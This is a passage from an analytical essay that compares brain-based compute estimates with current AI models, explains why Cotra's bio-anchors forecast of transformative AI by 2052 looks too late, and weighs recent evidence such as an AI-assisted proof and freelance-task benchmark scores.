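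Today's models also use far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the brain performs. Kimi K3 does about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second when it writes 100 tokens a second. This is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about one five-millionth of 10²⁰, the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's two figures. This makes 10²⁰ look very high as a requirement for writing programs or discussing science, though it does not show how much computation a system would need to do every human job.

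In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building trained networks directly into materials such as glass, with permanently fixed parameters. To explain why enormous networks might be useful, they note that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that its neurons are more complex than artificial ones. They suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹.

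They offer this as a hypothesis and say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models. The lowest figure works out to ten parameters per synapse, close to the six per synapse needed to imitate a neuron in one experiment. The highest works out to 10 million per synapse, and they give no calculation to support it. Even a model with 10¹⁵ parameters would be expensive to train. By the usual rule, training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10³² operations, or 100,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

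Conversely, one could argue that only part of the brain is relevant. Much of it controls the body or processes sensations, which a program may not need to do. If a model had to match only the language areas, which make up about 6% of the cortex, training would take roughly 160 times less compute by Cotra's formula. But language also draws on the rest of the cortex, and nobody knows which parts a machine could do without.

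Assumptions about how much computation a mind needs affect both forecasts of when AI will arrive and estimates of how many AI systems with human-like traits could exist. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) makes the second kind of estimate, using projections of the world's computing capacity.

### What went wrong with the 2052 forecast

By 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI much earlier than 2052. That February, in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander looked for the mistake in the 2052 forecast. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared a later version of Cotra's model with figures from Epoch AI.

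Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Developers also used about 3.6 times as much compute each year, so effective compute, which counts both kinds of growth, rose 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. Over six years, that difference compounds to about 700-fold.

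Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because progress on a narrow, well-defined test might be unusually fast. This adjustment made the forecast worse, but even the original rate was only 1.7-fold a year. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers had more left to improve.

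With the corrected growth rates, Crox's version of the model gives 2030. Alexander also reports that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon would hardly change Cotra's forecast, so the biological part of the calculation was not the main reason her forecast now looks too late.

Alexander's assessment supports the brain estimate less than it may seem to. Transformative AI had not arrived by 2026, so he compared the forecast with the expectations people held that year. If transformative AI does arrive in 2030, a brain estimate that was ten times too high or too low could still have given almost the right year.

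Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner, but for the wrong reason, since existing methods improved quickly and no entirely new approach replaced them. The closest thing to a new approach was the introduction in 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer, which Alexander considers too small a change to count. The change is still important for forecasts based on size, because these models gained ability without needing more parameters.

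He also argues that current systems rule out the short horizon, because they can already do tasks that take people hours but haven't transformed the world. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example rather than of a task. Developers train language models largely to predict the next token, and these models can still complete long tasks, which suggests that short examples teach more than she feared.

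### Current systems against the anchors

Internazionale gives an estimate of 10²⁷ operations for training GPT-6 Astra, about 1,000 times Cotra's figure for a human brain over 32 years. To compare this estimate with her anchors, we have to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, 10²⁷ operations in 2026 were equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ in 2020.

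| Anchor | Cotra's median | Compared with GPT-6 Astra, after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 70 times less |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 14 times more |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 4,000 times more |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 40,000 times more |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 140 million times more |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 140 billion times more |

GPT-6 Astra has passed the lifetime anchor but hasn't caused anything like a second Industrial Revolution so far, which is some evidence that this anchor was too low. At 10.7-fold growth, developers would reach the short-horizon median in about a year and the medium-horizon median in about four and a half years.

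AI's current abilities are harder to place on this scale. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the AI model of his employer, Anthropic, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI systems real projects that freelancers had been paid to do. Its work was judged to fall short of a professional's on nearly three in five projects.

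Thompson's estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 is about a thirtieth of the number of synapses in the human neocortex and a sixtieth of the size Cotra calculated. Newer models could be larger, but they would have to be far larger to reach either figure.

If Claude has fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, its help in solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years is strong evidence that not every advanced ability requires a network as large as the brain. The evidence about total computation is less clear. A model can work for a long time, and a developer can run many copies at once, so a search for a proof may use more computation than one mathematician's brain does in the same period. Alpöge also guided the work, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

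A model might still need to be as large as a brain to do everything that people do. The failed freelance projects are consistent with that, but a model could also fail because it cannot see its work as a client would, or because it loses track of a long project. The speed of improvement suggests that size is not the main obstacle. When researchers introduced the test in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The best score has since risen more than 16-fold, while the largest disclosed size of any model available to users has stayed near 3 trillion parameters. This comparison is weaker because Anthropic does not disclose the sizes of its models.

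Nobody has properly tested whether brain size is sufficient. No developer has published results for a network with 150 trillion parameters trained on as much text as a scaling law recommends. Size without enough training is clearly not sufficient. Carlsmith's claim that 10¹⁵ operations a second is probably enough doesn't settle the matter, because it applies only if someone has already found the right software.

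Brain size has been a poor guide to the particular abilities of AI models. Cotra thought her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She estimated that a mouse's brain has about a trillion synapses, so Kimi K3 has roughly three times as many parameters as a mouse has synapses. A single scale from bee to human does not describe Kimi K3's abilities, because it can write programs and explain physics, which no mouse can do, but has never had to find food or escape from a predator.

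Brain size may be more useful for estimating the total compute that transformative AI will need, but even a correct forecast of the date would be weak evidence that it is. Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 10 million, but at the recent rate of growth, developers would cross that range in less than seven years.
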